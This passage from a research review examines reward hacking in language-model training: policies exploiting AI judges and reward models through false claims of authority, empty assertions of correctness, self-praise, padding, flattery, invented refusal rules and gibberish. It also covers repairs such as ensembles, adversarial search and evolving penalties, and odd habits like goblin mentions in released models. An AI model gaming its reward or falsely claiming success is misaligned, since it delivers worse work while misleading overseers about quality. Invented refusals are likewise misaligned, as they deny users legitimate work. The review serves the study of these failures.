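The gold judge failed here partly because the judges used in training shared its weaknesses. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's written reasoning, policies fooled only the judge used in training, and the gold judge's grades fell as usual. Judges that learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning had probably picked up its weaknesses too. Gao and colleagues warned about such correlated errors, though their example, the answer "pothole", was much less extreme.

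These policies started from ordinary chatbots, and nobody planted the tricks or scrambled the vocabulary. The refusals are hard to classify because any reader would recognize them as refusals, but few would call an invented ban on essays an ordinary fault. Chatbots already sometimes refuse requests, cite policies and comment on their own answers, and each habit may have raised the grade a little by itself. If so, training could have built the strategy step by step without passing through a stage that scored poorly.

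### Planted biases

A judge may have many flaws, and a policy won't find them all at the same time. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws of their own to study when a policy finds them. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B judging its responses against a rubric. They also gave the judge model a second prompt to detect a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and added a bonus of 0.5 to the score of responses that had it. The score without the bonus served as the gold reward.

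The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, but it started anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain the difference, the researchers looked at responses from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. They divided the odds that a good response had the feature by the odds that a bad response did. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
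|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Self-praise | Medical questions | 460 | 0.57 |
| Fixed format | Following instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Particular words | Medical questions | 91 | 0.91 |
| Friendly tone | Medical questions | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Friendly tone | Following instructions | Never | – |
| Fixed format | Medical questions | Never | – |

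Features that accompanied good responses generally spread sooner, presumably because training on the real task was already reinforcing them. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since the features differ in other ways. For example, the policy produced the fixed format only 66% of the time when the researchers asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format also spread more slowly than the others once exploitation began. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare in their tasks for the policy to discover in time.

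The exploits were mundane, such as overuse of the word "empower", friendly offers of further help, and closing notes saying that the response met every requirement. They could still make the policy perform much worse. After training with a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after the same training without a bonus and 42.8 before any training. A bonus for a friendly tone did less harm, and the policy scored 43.2.

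Because the researchers created these flaws and chose the size of the bonus, the experiments can't show how often natural flaws lead to exploitation. They do suggest that a policy's existing behavior affects when it finds a flaw.

### Predicting which loophole a policy finds

Lyu and colleagues turned this idea into a measure that developers can calculate before training. They define a pattern's exposure as

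exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of responses sampled in each training step, p is the fraction of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and f is the fraction of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. Exposure is therefore the number of times per step that training should initially reward the pattern.

In one of their runs, N was 256. The policy wrote a false claim of authority in 2.13% of its responses, and the judge accepted such claims on 61% of problems, which gives an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern, an empty assertion that the answer was correct, on 90% of problems, but the policy wrote it in only 0.59% of its responses, so its exposure was about 1.4. As exposure predicts, the policy exploited the false claim of authority first, even though the other pattern fooled the judge more easily.

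The policy in all these experiments was Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with no KL penalty. On its own, it produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted every one would have given a total exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some of those answers (about a quarter in the main runs) replaced by the patterns.

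A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers that fit it and that the judge accepted had risen by five percentage points in two successive tests. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first pattern the policy exploited.

| Experiment | Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Judge's acceptance rate alone | Policy's frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 patterns planted | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
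| One of the 14 blocked by a rule | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Only two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The last two rows are the stronger tests, because the researchers recorded their predictions before training. They also chose runs where exposure disagreed with at least one of the simpler measures, which makes the simpler measures look worse than they would on randomly chosen runs.

In every run where the policy exploited the judge, the first pattern it exploited had an exposure of at least 1.92. Among the main runs on hard problems, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 13 runs whose highest exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the other eight. The number of steps before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure, as expected if exploitation takes a fixed number of rewards. In the main runs, the patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time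 exploitation began.

The researchers set the threshold using runs with four judges, then tested it on three others, including Qwen3.6. It correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs. In the other run, the highest exposure was 2.74, but no exploitation occurred. Exposure also correctly predicted which pattern would come first in all five runs where exploitation occurred.

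Higher accuracy on ordinary answers did not make a judge harder to exploit. One judge distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 97.9% accuracy, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three runs, because it was less likely to accept the planted patterns.

### Where the predictions failed

High exposure didn't lead to exploitation on easy problems, even when it reached 9.4. The training algorithm, GRPO, explains much of this, because it scales each reward relative to its group, here of eight responses. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the group, an accepted response is 1 − q above the average and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so the response receives a weight of

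√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

On hard problems, where the judge accepted about 20% of responses, this is about 1.9. On easy problems, where it accepted about 64%, the weight is only 0.7. An accepted exploit therefore changes the policy much more when honest attempts usually fail. (The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may have contributed.)

The same effect explains the one wrong prediction among the runs with a blocked pattern. The pattern with the highest exposure fooled the judge on 30% of problems, but the judge also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses. The pattern therefore offered almost no gain, and the policy exploited another one. Lyu and colleagues suggest subtracting the ordinary acceptance rate, and this corrected measure predicted exploitation slightly better overall.

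Exposure also can't predict what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern later spread and sometimes replaced the first, even when its original exposure was as low as 0.89. Each time, the judge accepted the second pattern more readily than the first. Once nearly every response is an exploit, a policy can improve its reward only by switching to one that works more often. The policy's existing habits therefore determine which exploit spreads first, but further training favors the judge's larger errors, as long as the policy still samples them.

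The biggest limitation is that someone has to list the patterns in advance. The researchers discovered the made-up policies only by reading the responses after training, and nobody would have thought to list them beforehand.

### How far training reaches

These experiments suggest that a flaw in the judge is not enough by itself to lead an optimizer to exploit it. In Lyu and colleagues' study, one judge accepted two of the 14 patterns on more than 60% of problems. But a policy without planted patterns produced only five responses with any of the 14 patterns among 76,800 samples, and exploitation never began.

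That policy might have needed more time. The researchers' formula for timing, extended far beyond the data, implies that an exposure of 0.03 would lead to exploitation after about 10,000 steps. The estimate is very rough, since a rare habit could disappear or spread for other reasons in the meantime. But Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed into near-empty answers without anyone planting that habit, and the policies that learned to make up rules had sampled at least a million responses by the end of training.

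Larger batches might also help a policy find rare exploits, because it samples more responses per step. But each update then averages over more ordinary responses too. Lyu and colleagues tested only one batch size, so their threshold of 1.92 may not apply to a large company's training runs.

The result of training depends on how far the policy has to move as well as how long it trains. If a policy produces one of the 14 patterns once in about 9,200 responses, always answering that way requires a KL divergence of only about 9 nats. Long, high-scoring gibberish is more than a thousand nats away, according to the earlier calculations. Training against AI judges has produced empty answers, undeserved claims of success and invented rules, all of which start from something the policy might already write. None of these runs produced text like the scrambled tokens that outscored GPT-5, although a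 policy also has less to gain from going that far when AI judges score on a fixed scale.

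## Attempts to remove the errors

When a policy exploits a reward model, developers can repair the model and train again. A few repairs should be enough if the model has only a few errors. But if errors arise wherever a network extends a pattern beyond its examples, training may just lead the policy to another error after each repair. Researchers have tried several kinds of repair since 2023. Most delayed or reduced the decline in quality, and a few prevented it for as long as the experiment ran.

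### Combining several reward models

A response that exploits an error in one reward model may not exploit an error in another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance, which is large when the models disagree.

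Suppose the five models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all of them score a second response 2.5. The first response wins on average score, 3 to 2.5, but the second wins on lowest score. The second also wins under the variance rule, which subtracts half the variance from the average, because the first response's variance of 4 lowers its score to 1.

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' experimental design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to add noise. Under best-of-n, the two cautious rules prevented overoptimization completely, even at n = 12,500. With noisy labels, these rules improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model, while plain averaging still led to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty, with a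 coefficient of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. *Magical Categories* describes this ambiguity, in which the same labels fit several concepts. Here, chance helped determine which concept a network learned.

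Ensembles worked best when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n selection on Reddit summarization, the summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the unoptimized policy's summaries 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Reinforcement learning still exploited faults that the ensemble's members shared. About 8% of a chatbot's answers in the human comparisons were lists, but after training against the ensemble about half were. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. They suggest that reward models score borderline responses differently but can all make the same mistake about responses far from the training data. Their reward models differed in random seed but shared an architecture, a source of pretraining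 text and a set of comparisons. If networks built this way tend to classify a molecular smiley face as a smile, five of them will probably all do so.

Much of the later work on ensembles aimed to reduce the computation they need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several such designs, including reward models that share most of their network and a method that averages the weights of several reward models into one. Sharing a pretrained network saves computation but loses the diversity that comes from pretraining each model separately, which was the kind that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

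Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that scores alone can't reveal an error shared by every judge in an ensemble. If four judges all give a response an 8, the response may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all four may overrate it by 5. Telling these cases apart requires some outside evidence of quality.

They also calculated how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. If J judges have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging

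J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. In one test, four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors that all the others share.

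In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than using a single judge did on average. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer about 37% of the time. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average.

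### Searching for errors before training finds them

Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models barely predicts the quality of ordinary responses. The gap between the models' scores had almost no correlation with gold reward (−0.05) among an unoptimized policy's responses, but a correlation of −0.70 among responses that an attacker had written to make the models disagree. Their method, Adv-RM, therefore uses disagreement to find bad responses instead of penalizing it during training.

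Adv-RM trains a language model as the attacker. Whenever the target reward model scores a response above the average for ordinary responses, the attacker earns

target's score − λ × second reward model's score

with λ between 8 and 12. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes. Against three leading public reward models, human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks, meaning that they preferred the response the target had scored lower. Each target had a different weakness. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on the others.

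To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with ordinary ones, labeled the ordinary ones as better, and retrained the model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality began to decline later. The process took about three times as much computing power as standard training.

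After two rounds of repair, the attack stopped working, but the reward model may still have had errors that the attacker could not find. The attacker relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any response that both overrate. Its examples also lacked variety, which may be why adding more than about 1,000 of them made the final policies worse. Zhang and colleagues later found gibberish with a different kind of search, but their target was not one of the repaired models, so it is unknown whether Adv-RM protects against such gibberish.

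*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that finds a reward model's errors without a second reward model. To find underrated responses, REFORM uses a language model trained to write good responses. At each step, it picks one of that model's most likely tokens that lowers the reward model's score, which tends to produce a good response with too low a score. To find overrated responses, it uses a language model trained on flipped preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. The researchers generated such variants for 5% of the training pairs, kept the ones that the reward model ranked wrongly, and retrained it on them.

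The repaired reward models lost less accuracy on average than the originals when another language model padded the test responses, or repeated, capitalized or misspelled the harmful words in them. They were about as accurate as the originals on unaltered responses. But REFORM is designed to keep its text fluent, so it is unlikely to find the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. It also relies on a model trained to write good responses still doing so while the search steers it, which doesn't always happen.

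Developers can repair written rubrics in a similar way. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), one AI agent writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion and another revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. When the agent wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric, accuracy was 72.8%, so trying to exploit the rubric accounted for much of the gain. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Still, Lyu and colleagues' experiments showed that accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee resistance to exploitation.

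### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

Finding every error in advance is probably impossible, so another approach is to distrust the reward model whenever a response is unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a way to do this for best-of-n sampling. The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, the numbers that one of its middle layers computes for a response. They trained it only on typical responses, so its predictions are accurate for these and tend to be worse for unusual ones. The method then picks the response with the highest value of

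score − λ × prediction error

This formula penalizes each response separately, whereas the inference-time pessimism of Huang and colleagues limits how far the whole distribution of responses can shift.

The researchers trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics and on a mixed set of reasoning problems. Each entry in the table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

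| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K and reduced it elsewhere. But the last column suggests that the method works partly by counteracting a bad reward model. Choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model beat the reward model alone on all three sets, and beat the combination on the two sets that the predictor had not trained on. This may work in mathematics because a model's correct solutions tend to resemble one another, but it would be a poor way to choose the best short story.

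Best-of-n also makes this an easy test, because all 512 candidates come from the original policy. Reinforcement learning would optimize against the predictor as well as the reward model, and could find strange responses whose features are easy to predict.

### Changing the target during training

An exploit spreads because the same trick earns a reward at every training step. To prevent this, *Rubric Dropout* randomly drops about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

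Dropout made the decline in gold reward smaller. In the science experiment with an 8-billion-parameter policy, gold reward fell by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout, and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. All three runs peaked at about the same level. In the medical experiment, 50% dropout raised average gold reward over the last 200 steps by only about two points, from 28.2% to 30.1%.

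Randomly dropping criteria can't remove the underlying error, because a response that fools the judge on every criterion gets full marks whichever criteria remain. The paper's analysis implies that dropout leaves the average direction of training unchanged, apart from a change of scale, and mainly adds noise to updates that depend heavily on one criterion. Near-duplicate criteria weaken even this effect. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. A variant that drops similar criteria together improved the results further.

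*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds new criteria in response to the policy's behavior. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses along with their scores. If it finds a bad habit that the reward model seems to reward, it adds a description of the habit to a list. A smaller model then checks every new response and subtracts half a point for each listed habit it finds.

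The Dynalize method was tested on counseling and story writing, with separate benchmarks used to measure quality. The policies started from a 35-billion-parameter model and were trained for 200 steps.

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
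| Story writing | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With penalties, the best and final scores were both higher, and the decline from best to final was less than half as large. Some of the remaining decline may be noise, since the best score is the highest of many measurements.

The penalties only take effect once a habit has become noticeable. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% in the run without penalties, and it rose just as fast in the run with them until a penalty for that opening took effect. Several of the most common habits never disappeared completely, so their penalties had to stay in place until the end. By then, replies still showed between one and two of the 20 listed habits on average, compared with more than four in the run without penalties. The list also can't include faults that the model writing it doesn't recognize.

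### Collecting fresh labels

The recognizer in Hibbard's 2001 proposal is frozen, so it would never get any of these repairs. Developers can instead keep retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's current responses, in the spirit of his 2004 revision.

Updating a reward model during training can make a large difference. *Cooper* (2025) describes a policy trained on mathematics problems against a fixed reward model. At around step 120, its accuracy on a separate test fell from 58% to below 52%, while its reward rose to nearly the maximum of 1. When the researchers updated the reward model alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%. But correct labels are easy to get for mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers. For most other requests, people or a stronger model have to supply the labels.

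Wolf and colleagues' four rounds of retraining on general instructions reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Their setup was demanding, with 6,000 training steps per round and a KL penalty of only 0.0001. They also combined the reward models from all the rounds by averaging the scores, taking the lowest score or averaging the models' weights, but none of these methods eliminated overoptimization.

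Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, but each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, so the fourth reward model learned from about four times as much data as the first. Part of the improvement may come from having more data, rather than from labels on the policy's latest responses.

Labeling known exploits may not be enough either. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the habits their penalties had uncovered, but a new policy still exploited it. Using evolving penalties with the retrained model improved the results again.

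A repaired reward may also be reliable only for policies like the one that exposed its errors. McKinney and colleagues showed in 2023 that a reward function learned during one policy's training can fail to train a new policy from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested for this in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New policies trained on the repaired rewards performed nearly optimally in all three. But the glucose policy got worse when it was trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair.

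The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that updating the reward model is not enough by itself. If the new labels come from the policy's own judgments, the policy can exploit those too, so the process still needs preference data from people. Otherwise, the policy and the reward model may settle into a form of exploitation that is harder to notice.

Even with human labels, each correction comes after the policy has produced the bad response. For a chatbot in training, this delay usually does little harm, because developers can read the responses, discard the policy and start another round. Baldo and colleagues, for example, trained a policy on the reward model alone and found the word "galactic" in almost all of its stories, but this harmed no readers. In Yudkowsky's scenario, however, the first molecular smiley faces appear only once the AI is very powerful,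 and by then people might not be able to retrain it.

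## What exploits look like in trained and released models

Developers don't find every error in a reward before they release a model, so released models keep some of the habits that training rewarded by mistake. Most of these habits are ordinary faults such as padding and flattery. A few are odd, such as frequent mentions of goblins, and hardly any are gibberish. The rarity of gibberish in released models doesn't show that reward errors rarely produce it, because a developer would never knowingly release a model that wrote it.

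### Three degrees of strangeness

Some models write sensible answers with something peculiar in them. This kind of exploit is neither mundane nor alien, so it belongs in a third category between the two. There is a simple test for whether an exploit belongs in each category.

A fault is mundane if an editor would recognize it from human writers. People also pad essays, flatter customers and turn simple explanations into bullet points.

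A habit is odd but readable if nothing in the request explains it but the response still makes sense as an attempt at the task. It usually takes many responses to notice one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They propose measuring how often a pattern appears where a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate, since word counts alone could also flag technical terms that need repeating.

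A response is alien if a person who sees it beside the prompt, without knowing its source, wouldn't guess that it was an attempt at the task. This test can be applied to a single response.

These categories describe how strange an exploit looks, which has little to do with how much harm it does. Flattery that confirms a false belief can do more harm than a page of gibberish, because people may act on the belief but are unlikely to act on gibberish.

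### Length and other ordinary faults

Excessive length is the best-documented exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models against learned reward models on three kinds of question. To find how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped responses whose lengths differed by no more than 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, a set of general questions, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when responses of similar length were compared. The remaining share was 27% for general conversation and 53% for technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

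The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because few responses from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%, but length still explained most of the gain.

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone, using the formula

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

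where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The resulting policy beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the learned reward model beat it in 58%. On general conversation the figures were 64% and 63%. AI judges made these comparisons, and such judges may favor length themselves. But that can't be the whole explanation. Choosing the longest of eight responses from the original WebGPT model gave longer answers than training on length did (141 tokens against 118), yet those answers won only 48% of the time. Training on length had evidently changed the content too.

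Developers have since tried to remove this bias, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. An unbiased reward model would prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often. An older model did no better than chance on answers of normal length but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

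Policies still exploit the older bias toward long answers where it remains. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a public benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Most of the extra length was unnecessary, since a method that rescales the reward according to length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping the average at 1,178 tokens.

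Another mundane fault is a bias toward confident wording. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was introduced with an admission of doubt. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound confident.

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate users too readily. The usual evaluations and preference signals had missed the problem, according to Wu and colleagues' review of verbal tics. The review also describes experiments on 2,405 people, in which validating advice made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they rated the validating assistants higher. At least part of the problem therefore lies in using human approval as the target, rather than in the reward model's learned concept of approval.

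### Where the goblins came from

The best-documented odd behavior in a released model is ChatGPT's tendency to mention goblins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to one reward signal.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those words too. The rate of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% since the launch and that of "gremlin" by 52%, though neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

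The rise after GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time the investigators found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

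Instructions to be playful might explain some of that. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to examine responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

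Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit of using these words had transferred.

Developers often reuse a model's own responses as examples for later training, and this second route made the habit harder to remove. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A model trained on such examples becomes more likely to write the same words, and its responses may become training examples in turn.

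OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting after launch, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) prints the instruction in full.

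This is good evidence, because OpenAI could examine the rewards, the training responses and the public's conversations together, which no outsider can. The comparison within each task is especially useful because it holds the request constant. The evidence for transfer is weaker, because two rates that rise together could have a common cause, and OpenAI doesn't describe a training run without the Nerdy reward for comparison.

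A later experiment makes the transfer more plausible. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small models on answers that mention goblins, always under the same system prompt, and then counted goblins under other prompts. They repeated this for 15 prompts and three other behaviors. The goblin habit spread widely when learned under "You are a helpful assistant" but mostly did not spread when learned under some other prompts. In general, a habit spread further when the training prompt left the model's internal state close to its usual one. Distance from that usual state correlated with how little the habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

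The models in this experiment imitated examples and earned no reward, so the experiment can't explain why a reward would favor goblins. It is closer to what happened when OpenAI reused old responses. The same researchers also limited the spread in reinforcement learning by adding a KL penalty for changing a reference persona. The models' rate of cheating on their tasks fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested.

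### Stories that end in weddings

An earlier case is stranger but rests on much thinner evidence. The pseudonymous researcher janus described it in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 essay on language models that keep returning to the same few outputs. Paul Christiano had told janus that he and his colleagues at OpenAI accidentally overoptimized a model for positive sentiment, as judged by a reward model. The model steered every story it was given to end in a wedding party. The transition was usually natural, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

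This is a second-hand anecdote, which janus introduces with "something like this". It includes no samples, reward scores or measure of how far the policy had drifted. The team had tried only prompts from a collection of fiction, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into it further.

The essay also needed a large correction. Most of its examples come from text-davinci-002, which janus and many others had wrongly believed was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on examples, and *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* finds that it collapsed more than models trained by reinforcement learning did. Repetitive output is therefore not enough to show that a policy has exploited a reward model. The correction doesn't affect the wedding story, which concerns a different model that was optimized against a learned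 reward.

If the anecdote is accurate, it resembles the molecular smiley faces in that one kind of output scored best regardless of the prompt, and the policy produced it everywhere. But a wedding party really is a happy event. The sentiment model's concept of happiness was probably only modestly wrong, rating weddings somewhat too far above other happy events. The larger mistake was maximizing positive sentiment at all, because people don't want every story to be as cheerful as possible.

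### Prose that AI judges admire

GPT-5's fiction may show a more alien kind of exploit. In August 2025 Christoph Heilig, an academic at the University of Munich, argued that OpenAI had optimized GPT-5 to write what other language models rate highly, and that some of its fiction is nonsense to human readers.

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes Heilig's later tests of models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then added more and more references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of ten. The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. One that received a high rating began with a corpus that "haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling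 in existential void". The models preferred nonsense even when Heilig let them reason first.

These tests show that several GPT models overrate a certain kind of nonsense, but Heilig wrote the nonsense himself. The rest of the claim, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on such ratings and that this is why its fiction reads as it does, remains a conjecture. Testing it would require OpenAI's training records, or at least a comparison of stories from before and after that training.

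The ratings may also have changed since the first tests. After Heilig published his earlier results, he noticed that GPT sometimes called his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that OpenAI had taught it to recognize them.

It isn't clear that people would reject all of this prose. Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told AFP that he wasn't sure human judgment was so different. New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that an allegedly AI-written story beat 7,806 others to become a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The novelist Louise Doughty chaired the judges. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) criticizes ChatGPT's literary style for piling up florid metaphors that don't really make sense, and finds the same formulas in the winning story. If AI wrote the story,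 then experienced human readers can also admire this style, at least in a mild form, and a reward for it would partly reflect human taste correctly.

### Placing the cases

The table places these cases beside the most striking ones from earlier experiments.

| Exploit | Where it appeared | Degree of strangeness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Many training runs | Mundane | Controlled experiments |
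| Excessive validation by GPT-4o | Released, then withdrawn | Mundane | The developer's account |
| Goblins | Several released models | Odd but readable | The developer's audit |
| Wedding parties | One internal model | Odd but readable | Second-hand anecdote |
| Pseudo-literary nonsense | Heilig's tests, perhaps GPT-5's fiction | Odd, and alien at its most extreme | Ratings tested, cause conjectured |
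| Summaries in which everyone "stubbornly postponees" | One heavily optimized policy | Odd, close to alien | Published samples |
| Opening phrases with no solution after them | Training against an AI judge | Between odd and alien | Published experiment |
| Gibberish that outscored GPT-5 | Deliberate attack | Alien | Published experiment |

Exploits are stranger in settings further from released products. Reports of alien text in released models are few and weak. Belshaw, in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "seemingly inventing their own internal language". Even if that is right, a private language would be an exploit only if some reward had favored it over ordinary writing.

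Evidence on the newest models is patchy. Wu and colleagues reviewed the current models of eight developers up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the models' verbal tics. Users reported both persistent habits and clearer prose.

### Why released models don't write gibberish

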